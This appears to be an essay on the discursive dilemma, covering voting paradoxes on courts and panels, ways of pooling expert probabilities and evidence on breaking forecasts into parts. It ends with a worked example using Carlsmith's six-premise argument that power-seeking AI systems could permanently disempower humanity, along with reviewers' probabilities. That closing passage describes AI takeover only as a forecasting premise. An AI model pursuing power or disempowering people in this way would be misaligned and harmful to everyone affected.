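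Adding premises can make a contradiction less likely. If members are evenly divided on everything, each premise passes only half the time, and as the group grows, the probability of a contradiction approaches 25% with two premises but 12.5% with three. Even division is a special case, though. List shows that with three premises, the probability of a contradiction tends to 1 if each member's probability of accepting all three rises from 12.5% to 12.6% and the probability of rejecting all three falls by the same amount. Only an enormous group would come close to that limit.

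The table assumes that a member's view of one premise is independent of her view of the next, so it probably overstates the risk of a contradiction for panels whose members differ mainly in how sceptical they are overall.

A contradiction can also be evidence about the conclusion. List proved that if members are right about each of two premises between 50% and 71% of the time, a large group almost always contradicts itself when both premises are true and almost never when either is false. The evidence is weaker on a small panel. With eleven members who are right 60% of the time, a contradiction occurs in about 40% of cases when both premises are true, 16% when only one is true and 6% when neither is. So if members err independently, a panel that contradicts itself has some reason to follow its votes on the premises.

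### When members' opinions are correlated

Members of real panels do not form their opinions separately, and they do not all have the same probability of accepting a premise. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) allows for both. In its model, each member has an underlying opinion from a fixed set, and these opinions can be coordinated in any way. Each opinion is a set of probabilities, from which the member's votes are drawn independently of the other members' votes. Liu and Xia asked what the highest and lowest probabilities of a contradiction would be across all possible choices of opinions.

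They proved that, as the group grows, each of these probabilities is exactly zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stays above some fixed level. The 1/√*n* pattern arises only if the conclusion amounts to a single premise or its denial. For a conjunctive argument with two or more premises and at least three voters, the probability therefore either shrinks exponentially or stays above some fixed level. The proof assumes that every combination of answers has at least some small chance of occurring.

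The menu determines which of these happens. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, each member has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises. However the adversary mixes these two types, a clear majority is likely to accept the conclusion, and the risk of a contradiction shrinks exponentially as the group grows. In another example, the first type of member is equally likely to hold any of the four views, while the second has a 4% chance of rejecting both premises and a 32% chance of holding each of the other views. Even the friendly chooser cannot eliminate the risk here. If she makes every member the first type, a large group still contradicts itself about a quarter of the time.

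This partly answers the objection that List's model is too simple, because the risk can persist even when members' opinions are coordinated. It does not show how often real panels have the kind of opinions that create this risk. Liu and Xia note that data are scarce because many groups that face this problem meet rarely, decide important matters and keep their votes private.

One hint comes from a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, cited by List, of three environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. The contradiction never arose because voters did not also vote on the combination as a whole, which they would presumably have rejected.

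### A coerced confession

Courts supply the best-documented cases because judges publish their reasons. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the case of Oreste Fulminante, who had been sentenced to death for murdering his stepdaughter. While in prison for another crime, he had confessed to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who offered to protect him from other prisoners. The trial court let the jury hear this confession and a second one that Fulminante later made to the informant's future wife.

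The justices had to decide whether the first confession was coerced, in which case the jury should not have heard it. They also had to decide whether a conviction could survive such a mistake if it was harmless, meaning that it made no difference to the verdict beyond a reasonable doubt. If so, they had to decide whether this mistake was harmless. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and the mistake could not be excused. The opinions that each justice wrote or joined give these votes:

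| | Coerced? | Can such a mistake be excused if harmless? | Was it harmless? | New trial, on the justice's own views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no view given | no |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | no (5–4) |

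The last column follows from the others, because a justice who found no coercion had no mistake to correct. The majority's answers to the three questions required a new trial, but only four justices thought Fulminante was entitled to one. The case has the same structure as the contract case, with coercion as one premise and the absence of an excuse as the other.

Justice Kennedy resolved the contradiction by accepting the finding of the other five justices on coercion. He wrote that his own view "does not command a majority" and supplied the fifth vote for a new trial. He said he did this to give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a death penalty case. His deference produced the verdict that a premise-based vote would have given. If he had voted on his own view of the whole case, the conviction would have stood.

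### Two grounds that both fail

The reverse pattern appeared in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949). Federal courts can hear certain lawsuits between citizens of different states, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this extended to citizens of the District of Columbia. *Bonus 117* (Vladeck, 2025), an issue of Vladeck's newsletter about the Court, describes the two arguments for including them. One was that the District counts as a state under the article of the Constitution that defines the federal courts' powers. The other was that Congress could extend those powers beyond what the article provides.

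Two justices accepted the first argument and three others accepted the second. A majority rejected each argument, but these five justices formed a majority for letting the lawsuits proceed, which is the disjunctive form of the dilemma. The Court followed the vote on the outcome. An issue-by-issue vote would have closed the federal courts to these lawsuits.

So the same court reached the premise-based result in one case and the conclusion-based result in the other. It usually votes on the outcome, and Kennedy departed from that practice by deferring.

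### Counting the recorded cases

Cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court considers whether to follow an earlier decision are one group that has been counted fairly systematically. *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Friedman and Weymark, 2021) builds on work by the legal scholar David Cohen, who observed that a question about precedent contains two others: whether the earlier decision is good law and whether it applies to the present case. If both answers are yes, the Court should follow the precedent.

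In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers wanted to challenge executive branch spending that they said promoted religion. An earlier case had let taxpayers challenge similar spending that Congress had authorised. Seven of the nine justices treated the earlier case as good law, and six thought it applied. Only four held both views, so the taxpayers lost five to four.

Cohen found eleven cases of this kind in the Court's history up to 2010. He searched for decisions without a majority opinion, narrowed them to those with language about overruling a precedent, and read the cases that remained. Friedman and Weymark used a similar method for 2010 to 2018. They found one plausible example among nineteen cases without a majority opinion, and that one depends on how one reads Justice Scalia's opinion.

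These counts cannot show how often the contradiction occurs in general. They cover only disputes about precedent, and Friedman and Weymark looked only at cases in which the justices had failed to agree on their reasons. The Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases and tends to hear hard ones, so contradictions may be more common there than in ordinary courts.

However, the written record can hide these contradictions, because a judge who rejects a conjunctive claim has to explain only one failed premise. In the contract case, Judge 1 might write only that there was no breach, and Judge 2 only that there was no contract, while Judge 3 would accept both premises. The record would then show one vote each way on each premise, and readers could not tell that a majority of the judges accepted each one.

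Judges may also withhold their views on purpose. Friedman and Weymark report an argument by the legal scholars Post and Salop about *Hoffman v. Connecticut Department of Income Maintenance*, a 1989 case on when people can sue a state. The published opinions contain no contradiction, but they would have if Scalia had stated his likely view on an issue he left open. His colleagues might then have responded in a way that reversed the result.

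France's Constitutional Council releases its complete minutes after 25 years, and these can include disagreements that the published decisions leave out. Mongin and Ferey have found examples of the dilemma in the minutes. They suspect that in a 1985 case about an education law, one member drafted the decision in a way that concealed the dilemma.

The same problem affects expert panels. A panel that publishes only its final recommendation leaves no evidence of a contradiction, however its members judged the premises. If it publishes several votes, they can contradict each other only if the answers to the earlier questions determine the answer to the last. Suppose medical advisers vote that a device is safe, that it has not been shown to work, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. One adviser could consistently hold all three views. She might think the evidence of a benefit falls short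 of the required standard but still find the likely benefit worth a very small risk. Votes on safety and effectiveness do not settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because that is a further judgment of degree.

### Which procedure people choose

Few researchers have studied what people do when they notice the contradiction. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), the psychologist Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a story about a company whose seven administrators had to decide whether an employee fitted a position that required someone young and trilingual. Four thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants saw all the votes and rated which procedure they preferred.

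Bonnefon varied two details. Some participants read that everyone wanted the position, others that nobody did. For some, he replaced "trilingual" with strong experience in managing teams, which is harder to combine with being young. The share who preferred separate votes on the criteria, the premise-based procedure, was:

| Criteria | Position everyone wants | Position nobody wants |
|---|---|---|
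| Young and trilingual | 50% | 35% |
| Young and experienced in management | 52% | 42% |

People were more willing to vote on the criteria when doing so benefited the employee. They were also slightly more willing when the criteria rarely went together. Bonnefon suggests that if hardly anyone can meet both criteria, people settle for a candidate who has a majority on each.

Simplicity mattered much more than either detail. Most participants found a single vote on the employee's overall fit simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. Simplicity ratings accounted for about 16% of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5% for the desirability of the position and 0.5% for the compatibility of the criteria. But Bonnefon did not manipulate simplicity, so people may have rated a procedure as simple partly because they liked it. He also always presented the vote on overall fit first.

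Bonnefon (2009) tested whether the same person would switch procedures in a follow-up study, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*. He showed 260 people seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was competent and motivated. Four of the experts judged the employee competent and four judged the employee motivated, but only two judged the employee to be both. Later the same participants saw the same pattern of votes with the labels "incompetent" and "unmotivated". In the first version, 61% chose the premise-based answer, that the employee was competent and motivated. In the second, only 45% chose the premise-based answer, that the employee was incompetent and unmotivated.

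A second experiment, with 244 other people, used a disjunctive question: whether the employee was competent or motivated. Three of the seven experts judged the employee competent and three judged the employee motivated, but five saw at least one of these qualities. The conclusion-based procedure therefore favoured the employee, and 57% of participants chose its answer. When the labels were negative, the same procedure counted against the employee, and 44% chose its answer.

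In both experiments, people tended to prefer whichever procedure was more favourable to the employee. Bonnefon's later review, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (2011), suggests that people may be choosing the procedure that best avoids the mistake they worry about most, such as wrongly calling someone incompetent. That would be reasonable, since the two procedures lead to different errors, but he notes that the preference could also be an automatic reaction to the wording.

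The shifts were modest, and all participants saw the positive version first, so the order could have contributed. The participants were members of the public recruited by psychology students, and they had nothing at stake. Experts who care about a forecast might behave differently. But if they share this tendency, a panel that chooses its procedure after seeing the votes is in effect choosing its conclusion, so it should settle the procedure beforehand.

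Research on juries suggests that people may like the premise-based approach better after using it. Bonnefon cites a 1983 study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, in which juries that discussed the facts before the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied. In a 1991 experiment, Kameda had some groups combine their opinions before members had committed to a verdict. In these groups, people who disagreed with the group's decision accepted it more readily. These studies concern how groups deliberate, so they don't show what happens when votes on the premises and the conclusion conflict.

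People may also need help applying the premise-based procedure. While testing his materials, Bonnefon found that many participants could not apply it correctly when asked to.

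## When experts give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers

An expert who thinks each of six independent premises is 80% likely should think it only 26% likely that all six are true, since 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. If her threshold for accepting a claim is 50%, she accepts every premise but rejects the conclusion that all six are true. A majority vote can produce the same pattern of answers, but hers involves no disagreement between people, and her probabilities are consistent.

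A panel that collects credences instead of votes avoids this problem, because nobody has to turn 80% into a yes. But it still has to choose whether to pool the credences for each premise and multiply the results, or multiply each expert's credences and pool the resulting credences in the conclusion. When experts disagree, the two methods can give very different answers.

### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, trace it to the assumptions that a high probability is enough to accept a proposition and that a person should accept whatever follows from the propositions she accepts. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so she accepts that each one will lose. She must then conclude that no ticket will win, although she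 knows that one will.

The lottery paradox has the same structure as the discursive dilemma, with possible worlds in place of voters. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, imagine someone who considers three possible worlds equally likely. Each of three propositions is false in a different world and true in the other two. She is therefore 67% confident in each proposition and certain that they are not all true. If we replace each world with a voter who accepts whatever is true in it, the votes match those of the three workers, who passed every premise by two to one although none of them accepted all three.

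The formula for safe supermajorities therefore also applies to one person's acceptance threshold. With *k* premises, a threshold of at least *k*/(*k* + 1), or about 86% for six premises, prevents her from accepting every premise while also accepting that the conclusion is false. But at that threshold, the person in the opening example takes no position on any of the premises or on the conclusion, because she is only 80% sure of each premise and 74% sure that the conclusion is false.

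More complicated rules for turning credences into beliefs face similar limits. Dietrich and List considered rules that work for any consistent credences, keep certainties as they are, and decide each proposition by the credence in that proposition alone. Using the version of Arrow's theorem for yes-or-no judgments, they showed that, except in limiting cases, no such rule always produces consistent and complete beliefs. If a person may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from her beliefs, the only possible rule is to believe just what she is certain of.

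A panel's votes can reflect this effect, disagreement between its members, or both. Suppose ten experts each assign a probability of 80% to each of six premises and vote yes on anything they consider more than 50% likely. Every premise then passes unanimously and the conclusion fails unanimously, although the experts agree about everything. In a discursive dilemma, by contrast, each member's yes-or-no answers are consistent. Readers can distinguish the two cases from complete ballots, but not always from vote totals.

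The difference matters when a panel chooses a remedy. If the ten experts who agree used the premise-based procedure, they would accept a conclusion that all of them consider 26% likely. They can solve this problem by reporting 26%. If experts disagree, the panel must still decide how to combine the credences they report.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

Suppose each expert *i* gives credence *a*ᵢ to one premise and *b*ᵢ to another, and considers the premises independent. Her credence in the conclusion is then *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. Let *ā* and *b̄* be the panel's average credences in the premises. The *covariance* of the experts' answers is the average of (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*). It is positive if experts who give high answers on one premise tend to give high answers on the other, and negative if they tend to give low ones. Multiplying out the brackets and taking the average gives

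average of *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ = *ā* × *b̄* + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The average of the experts' conclusions therefore differs from the product of their average premises by exactly the covariance. These two pairs of experts have the same average credence of 50% in each premise:

| Expert 1's credences | Expert 2's credences | Their conclusions | Average of conclusions | Product of average premises | Covariance |
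|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 9% and 9% | 9% | 25% | −0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 81% and 1% | 41% | 25% | +0.16 |

The experts in the top row doubt different premises but agree that the conclusion is 9% likely. If the panel averages the premises first, it reports 25%, which is higher than either expert's estimate. This resembles the yes-or-no votes in which a panel accepts a conclusion that all its members reject. In the bottom row, one expert is optimistic about every premise and the other is sceptical of them all, so averaging the premises first gives a lower result than averaging their conclusions.

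The contract case fits the same equation if a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Each premise averages 2/3, so the product is 4/9, but only 1/3 of the judges find the defendant liable, so the covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. When a panel votes yes or no on a conjunctive argument and the two procedures disagree, the premise-based procedure is always the one more favourable to the conclusion, whereas with credences either procedure can be.

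Averaging the experts' probabilities for the conclusion is like picking one expert at random and believing her about everything, while multiplying their average probabilities for the premises is like picking an expert at random again for each premise. The panel in the bottom row should therefore prefer 41% if the experts hold rival views of the whole subject and one of those views is probably right. The 25% figure makes more sense if knowing who is right about one premise doesn't help predict who is right about the other.

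The gap can grow with the number of premises. Suppose half of a panel gives 95% to each of six premises and the other half gives 50%. The optimists consider the conclusion 74% likely and the sceptics 2%, for an average of 38%. But the average credence in each premise is 72.5%, which gives the conclusion a probability of 0.725⁶, or 15%. Disagreement about which premises are weak has a smaller effect at moderate credences. If two experts each give 90% to three premises and 70% to the other three, but doubt opposite sets, both put the conclusion at 25%, while multiplying the average credences gives 26%.

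Readers therefore cannot work out the experts' average credence in the conclusion from a report that gives only their average credence in each premise. That average has the same limits as the share of a panel that accepts every premise. If the average credence in each of six premises is 80%, the average credence in the conclusion could be anything from 0% to 80%.

### Chains in which each step assumes the earlier ones

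In many arguments, experts estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier steps are true. An expert can then multiply her probabilities without assuming that the steps are independent. If expert *i* gives probability *p*ᵢ to the first step and *q*ᵢ to the second step given the first, she gives probability *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ to both being true.

If the panel pools the whole argument linearly, with weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, it gives the first step Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and both steps Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. Its probability for the second step, assuming the first, is the ratio of the two:

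Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the experts' answers on the second step, but with weights *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. If two experts start with equal weights, one who gave the first step 90% counts nine times as much on the second step as one who gave it 10%. If the first expert also gives the second step 90% and the other gives it 10%, the pooled probability of the second step is 0.41/0.5, or 82%. If the panel averages the steps separately, the weights stay equal and the second step gets 50%.

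On a longer chain, an expert's weight at each step is proportional to *w*ᵢ times the product of the probabilities she gave the earlier steps. In the panel of optimists at 95% and sceptics at 50%, the optimists have 96% of the weight at the sixth step. The pooled probability of that step, given the earlier ones, is 93%, although half the panel gave it 50%.

Bayes' rule gives a reason for this weighting. Suppose exactly one expert has the right model of the subject, and *w*ᵢ is the probability that it is expert *i*. If the first step turns out to be true, each *w*ᵢ should be scaled in proportion to the probability that expert gave the step, so the sceptic who gave it 10% loses credibility relative to the optimist who gave it 90%.

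This reason is weaker when different steps call for different expertise. An engineer may doubt that a factory will leak a chemical but know a lot about how far the chemical would spread if it did. Linear pooling of the whole argument would give her answer on the spread little weight because she thinks a leak is unlikely. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each step separately avoids this, and the panel can also give each expert more weight on her own speciality.

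But when a panel averages each step separately, the result depends on how the questionnaire divides the argument. If one expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both put the chance that both steps hold at 9%. The panel reports 9% if the questionnaire merges the steps into one, but 25% if it keeps them apart, because each step then averages 50%. Averaging the experts' conclusions gives 9% either way.

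### Premise-based pooling

Dietrich and List (2017) studied premise-based procedures for pooling probabilities in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. Their main condition, *independence on premises*, requires the panel's probability for each premise to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that premise. The panel's probability for the conclusion may also depend on other information, such as how closely the experts think the premises are connected. Multiplying the premises' pooled probabilities is therefore just the version of the approach in which the panel treats the premises as independent.

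They combined this condition with a requirement to preserve agreement. In its strongest form, if all the experts are certain of any proposition at all, including a complicated combination of premises, the panel must be certain of it too. Weaker forms apply to fewer propositions. Each form forces the panel to pool the premises linearly, with the same weights for every premise, if the premises are connected in a certain way:

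| Unanimous certainty that the panel must preserve | When it must pool the premises linearly |
|---|---|
| About any proposition | There are at least three premises, and they (or their denials) do not form a line in which each implies the next |
| About a premise, or that one premise implies another | Some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three premises or denials |
| About a premise only | The premises are path-connected, and some of them (or their denials) divide the possibilities into three or more exclusive cases |

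A short argument shows why the strongest version requires weighted averages. Dietrich and List derive from their conditions that the panel must pool every premise in the same way. Suppose every expert is certain that exactly one of three premises is true. Each expert's three credences then add up to 100%, and the panel's must too. This must hold however the experts divide the 100%, so pooling has to preserve sums. If every expert's credence in one premise is the sum of her credences in the other two, the same must be true of the panel's credences. Only weighted averages always preserve sums. The argument fails with just two logically independent premises, and other pooling rules remain possible in that case.

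In the yes-or-no case, similar conditions lead to dictatorship, as in Dietrich and Mongin's theorem on premise-based voting. Dietrich and List (2014) trace both results to the same kind of requirement in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. If a yes is 1 and a no is 0, a weighted average of the members' answers is usually a fraction. It is guaranteed to be 0 or 1 only if one member has all the weight. In the contract case, equal weights give a probability of 2/3 that the contract is valid, a compromise the court could not express as a yes-or-no judgment.

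These theorems do not justify averaging the experts' probabilities for each premise and multiplying the results. Suppose one expert is certain that the first premise is true and the second false, and another is certain of the reverse. Both are certain that the conclusion is false, but each premise averages 50%, so multiplying gives the conclusion a probability of 25%. This method therefore violates the two stronger requirements in the table and meets only the weakest, which allows many pooling rules when the premises are logically independent. For instance, the panel could take medians or give a toxicologist extra weight on toxicology.

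Dietrich and List accept that a panel may want only the weakest requirement, because agreement about a conclusion can be spurious. A panel that wants to keep such agreement can instead average the experts' probabilities for every combination of premises. Its probability for the conclusion is then the average of the experts' probabilities for it, and the averages for the individual premises are the same as before.

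That method can lead a panel to treat premises as strongly connected even though each expert considers them independent. If one expert gives both premises 90% and the other gives both 10%, the panel ends up with 50% for each premise and 41% for both together, whereas independent premises would give 25%. The connection makes sense if learning that one premise is true would show which expert to trust about the other. Otherwise, it results only from the averaging.

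### Medians and geometric pooling

Panels often report medians to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, but medians can make it matter even more whether the panel aggregates before or after combining the premises. Suppose three experts follow the pattern of the contract case, with credences in the two premises of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.9 and 0.9. Multiplying each expert's credences gives conclusions of 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9%. The median credence in each premise is 0.9, and multiplying those medians gives 81%.

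| Pooling method | Pool each premise, then multiply | Multiply, then pool the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40% | 33% |
| Median | 81% | 9% |
| Geometric pooling | 46% | 26% |

When a panel takes the median of its experts' probabilities, the discursive dilemma can appear as a gap of 72 percentage points between the premise-based and conclusion-based answers. With an odd number of experts, the median is above 50% exactly when a majority of them give a probability above 50%, so taking medians has the same problems as majority voting.

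A median can also hide how divided a panel is. Suppose six of eleven experts consider a conclusion 2% likely and five consider it 74% likely. The median is 2% and the average is about 35%. If one of the six switches to 74%, the median jumps to 74%, while the average rises only to about 41%.

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the experts' probabilities for each possibility, takes the *n*th root for *n* experts, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Without rescaling, pooling the premises and pooling the conclusion would give the same result, because the geometric mean of several products equals the product of the geometric means. Both would give 19% in the example. But the panel would then give the first premise 43% and its denial 21%, which don't add up to 100%.

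Rescaling brings the order problem back, because the answer depends on which possibilities the panel lists. The panel gets 26% if it lists only "conclusion true" and "conclusion false", but 46% if it lists all four combinations of true and false premises, the same as when it pools the premises and multiplies. Unlike linear pooling, geometric pooling over all four combinations keeps the premises independent if every expert thinks they are.

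When an argument is a chain of conditional steps, geometric pooling of the whole argument doesn't weight experts' later answers by their earlier ones. An expert's probability for the first step is a factor in the probabilities of both "both steps true" and "only the first step true", so it cancels when the panel calculates the probability of the second step given the first. The main drawback is that any expert has a veto, since one answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%.

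### Evidence on when to combine the experts

Risk analysts often ask experts about the parts of a quantity and then put the parts together. Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, compared combining the experts' answers before this step with combining them after it. Combining them first gave smaller errors with less variance. In a simulation, the difference could be quite small on average, but with real data it was large enough to matter for individual decisions.

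The average difference can be so small because random errors mostly cancel whether the panel averages the premises or the conclusions. Suppose the right answer on each of six independent premises is 80%, and ten experts' answers scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The panel's estimate of the conclusion then has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points if it averages the premises first and 4.0 points if it averages the conclusions. The large gaps arise when experts differ systematically, as the optimists and sceptics did, and the better method then depends on why they differ.

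A related choice arises when each expert gives probabilities for a range of possible values of a quantity. The panel can average the experts' median estimates, or average their probability distributions and take the median of the result. Over 49 studies, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging the distributions reduced prediction error by 29% compared with averaging the medians. Weighting experts by their performance reduced error by 43% when applied to the medians and 58% when applied to the distributions, compared with the same equal-weighted average of medians.

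These studies show that the order of steps can matter in practice, although they concern quantities rather than probabilities multiplied along a chain. However, *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers who run trials on rare diseases, describes the evidence for pooling distributions as mixed and considers simple averaging of the experts' estimates a reasonable option. It also warns against treating an expert's estimates for the treated and untreated groups as independent, since she is likely to anchor one on the other.

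### Whether breaking a question into parts helps

All these methods assume that it is worth asking about the parts. For quantities, it often is. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating components and multiplying them. They expected multiplication to help when the answer was a very large number of which people had little idea. The typical error factors, where 1 means a correct answer, included:

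| Quantity | Direct estimate | Multiplied components |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Multiplying components improved accuracy for five of the six very large quantities and reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. Decomposition did badly on the question about immigrants partly because people found the components no easier to estimate than the total. A broader review, *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), lists 17 comparisons of decomposition with other approaches. Decomposition reduced error by 35% on average in the nine that measured the change.

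These gains from decomposition may not carry over to ordinary probabilities. People who can't picture 24 million accidents may still have a reasonable sense of what 30% means, so decomposition would have less to correct. Decomposition could help more with very small probabilities, which are as hard to picture as very large numbers.

Mistakes in the same direction also compound. MacGregor and Armstrong note that two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. If experts give each of six premises a probability of 72% when 80% would be right, the calculated probability of the conclusion falls from 26% to 14%. Random mistakes partly cancel, but the product still has a larger error than any single answer. If each of six answers has an independent random error of 10% of its value, the product has an error of about 25%. A direct estimate of the conclusion would then be more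 reliable if its error were smaller than that. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general model of this trade-off, in which the random error of the result depends on the characteristics of the component judgments.

*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports a more direct test for probabilities, in which 36 people forecast real events and compound events. The compound probabilities that the researchers calculated from people's answers about the parts were no better calibrated than the ones people gave directly, and no better at separating events that happened from events that did not. The participants had no training in forecasting, so experienced forecasters might gain more.

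Few other studies have tested multiplication on yes-or-no forecasts. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found little support for the method or for its critics, some of whom argue that it reliably underestimates the probability of events. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research in the previous 25 years. They warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering many questions tires people. The post estimates that four forecasters could run an experiment of 70 forecasts in under six hours.

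AI forecasters make larger experiments easier to run. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four language models from 2024, using 100 questions about future events. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Compared with a plain request for a forecast, a prompt to break the event into parts raised the score by 0.007, and a prompt to build an estimate from rough components raised it by 0.008. Neither change was statistically significant.

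*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a different method. For each of 500 questions, an AI system wrote three to five subquestions, and a model researched and forecast each one. Another model received this material before forecasting the main question. With the subquestions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better with them in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. But the model could weigh or ignore the subforecasts and did not multiply them. It also had more research to draw on, so the improvement may have come from the extra information.

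## A worked case: the six-premise argument for AI catastrophe

One of the best-known arguments that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe is a conjunction of six premises, and many people have published a probability for each. Carlsmith (2021) set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters then answered his questions. Of the nine reviewers who gave a probability for every premise, a majority accepts each premise, but only one accepts the conclusion.

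All these estimates date from 2021 to 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so they are useful as evidence about how a panel's answers combine, not as current forecasts.

### The premises and Carlsmith's numbers

The argument concerns AI systems that can do some tasks better than the best humans, where the tasks are ones that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". By an *existential catastrophe* he means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. His premises all concern the period up to 2070:

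| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, April 2021 | Chance that this and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
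| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The product of the six is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises.

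He warns readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, and when he tried high-end answers for every premise, the result was about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises. Raising the first five numbers from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% is enough to double the product of all six.

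### How the reviewers would have voted

The form that reviewers filled in, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for rough subjective probabilities of loosely defined claims. These are the published answers of the nine who gave all six, with their stated probability for the conclusion, which did not have to equal the product of their other answers:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated conclusion |
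|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
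| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| **Number giving 50% or more** | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| **Number giving more than 50%** | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

The reviewers gave probabilities rather than votes, but a probability of 50% or more can be counted as a vote to accept. Every premise then passes with between six and nine of the nine votes. Voting on the premises would therefore commit the panel to the view that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, but if the panel voted on the conclusion, it would reject that view by eight to one.

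Support falls from a majority to one person in two stages, with different causes. In the first stage it falls to four reviewers (Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland and Nanda), the only ones who accept all six premises. This is the discursive dilemma, because different people reject different premises. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel doubt that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. They also doubt that, if such systems are feasible, alignment will be as difficult as the argument claims or failures will grow into disempowerment. Tarsney and Anonymous 1 reject only the premise about high-impact failures. Thorstad rejects four premises but accepts the one about timelines.

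The nine reviewers rejected premises twelve times in total. Depending on how those rejections overlapped, between zero and six reviewers could have accepted the whole argument. If Tarsney and Anonymous 1 had agreed with the majority about high-impact failures, six would have accepted every premise and there would have been no dilemma.

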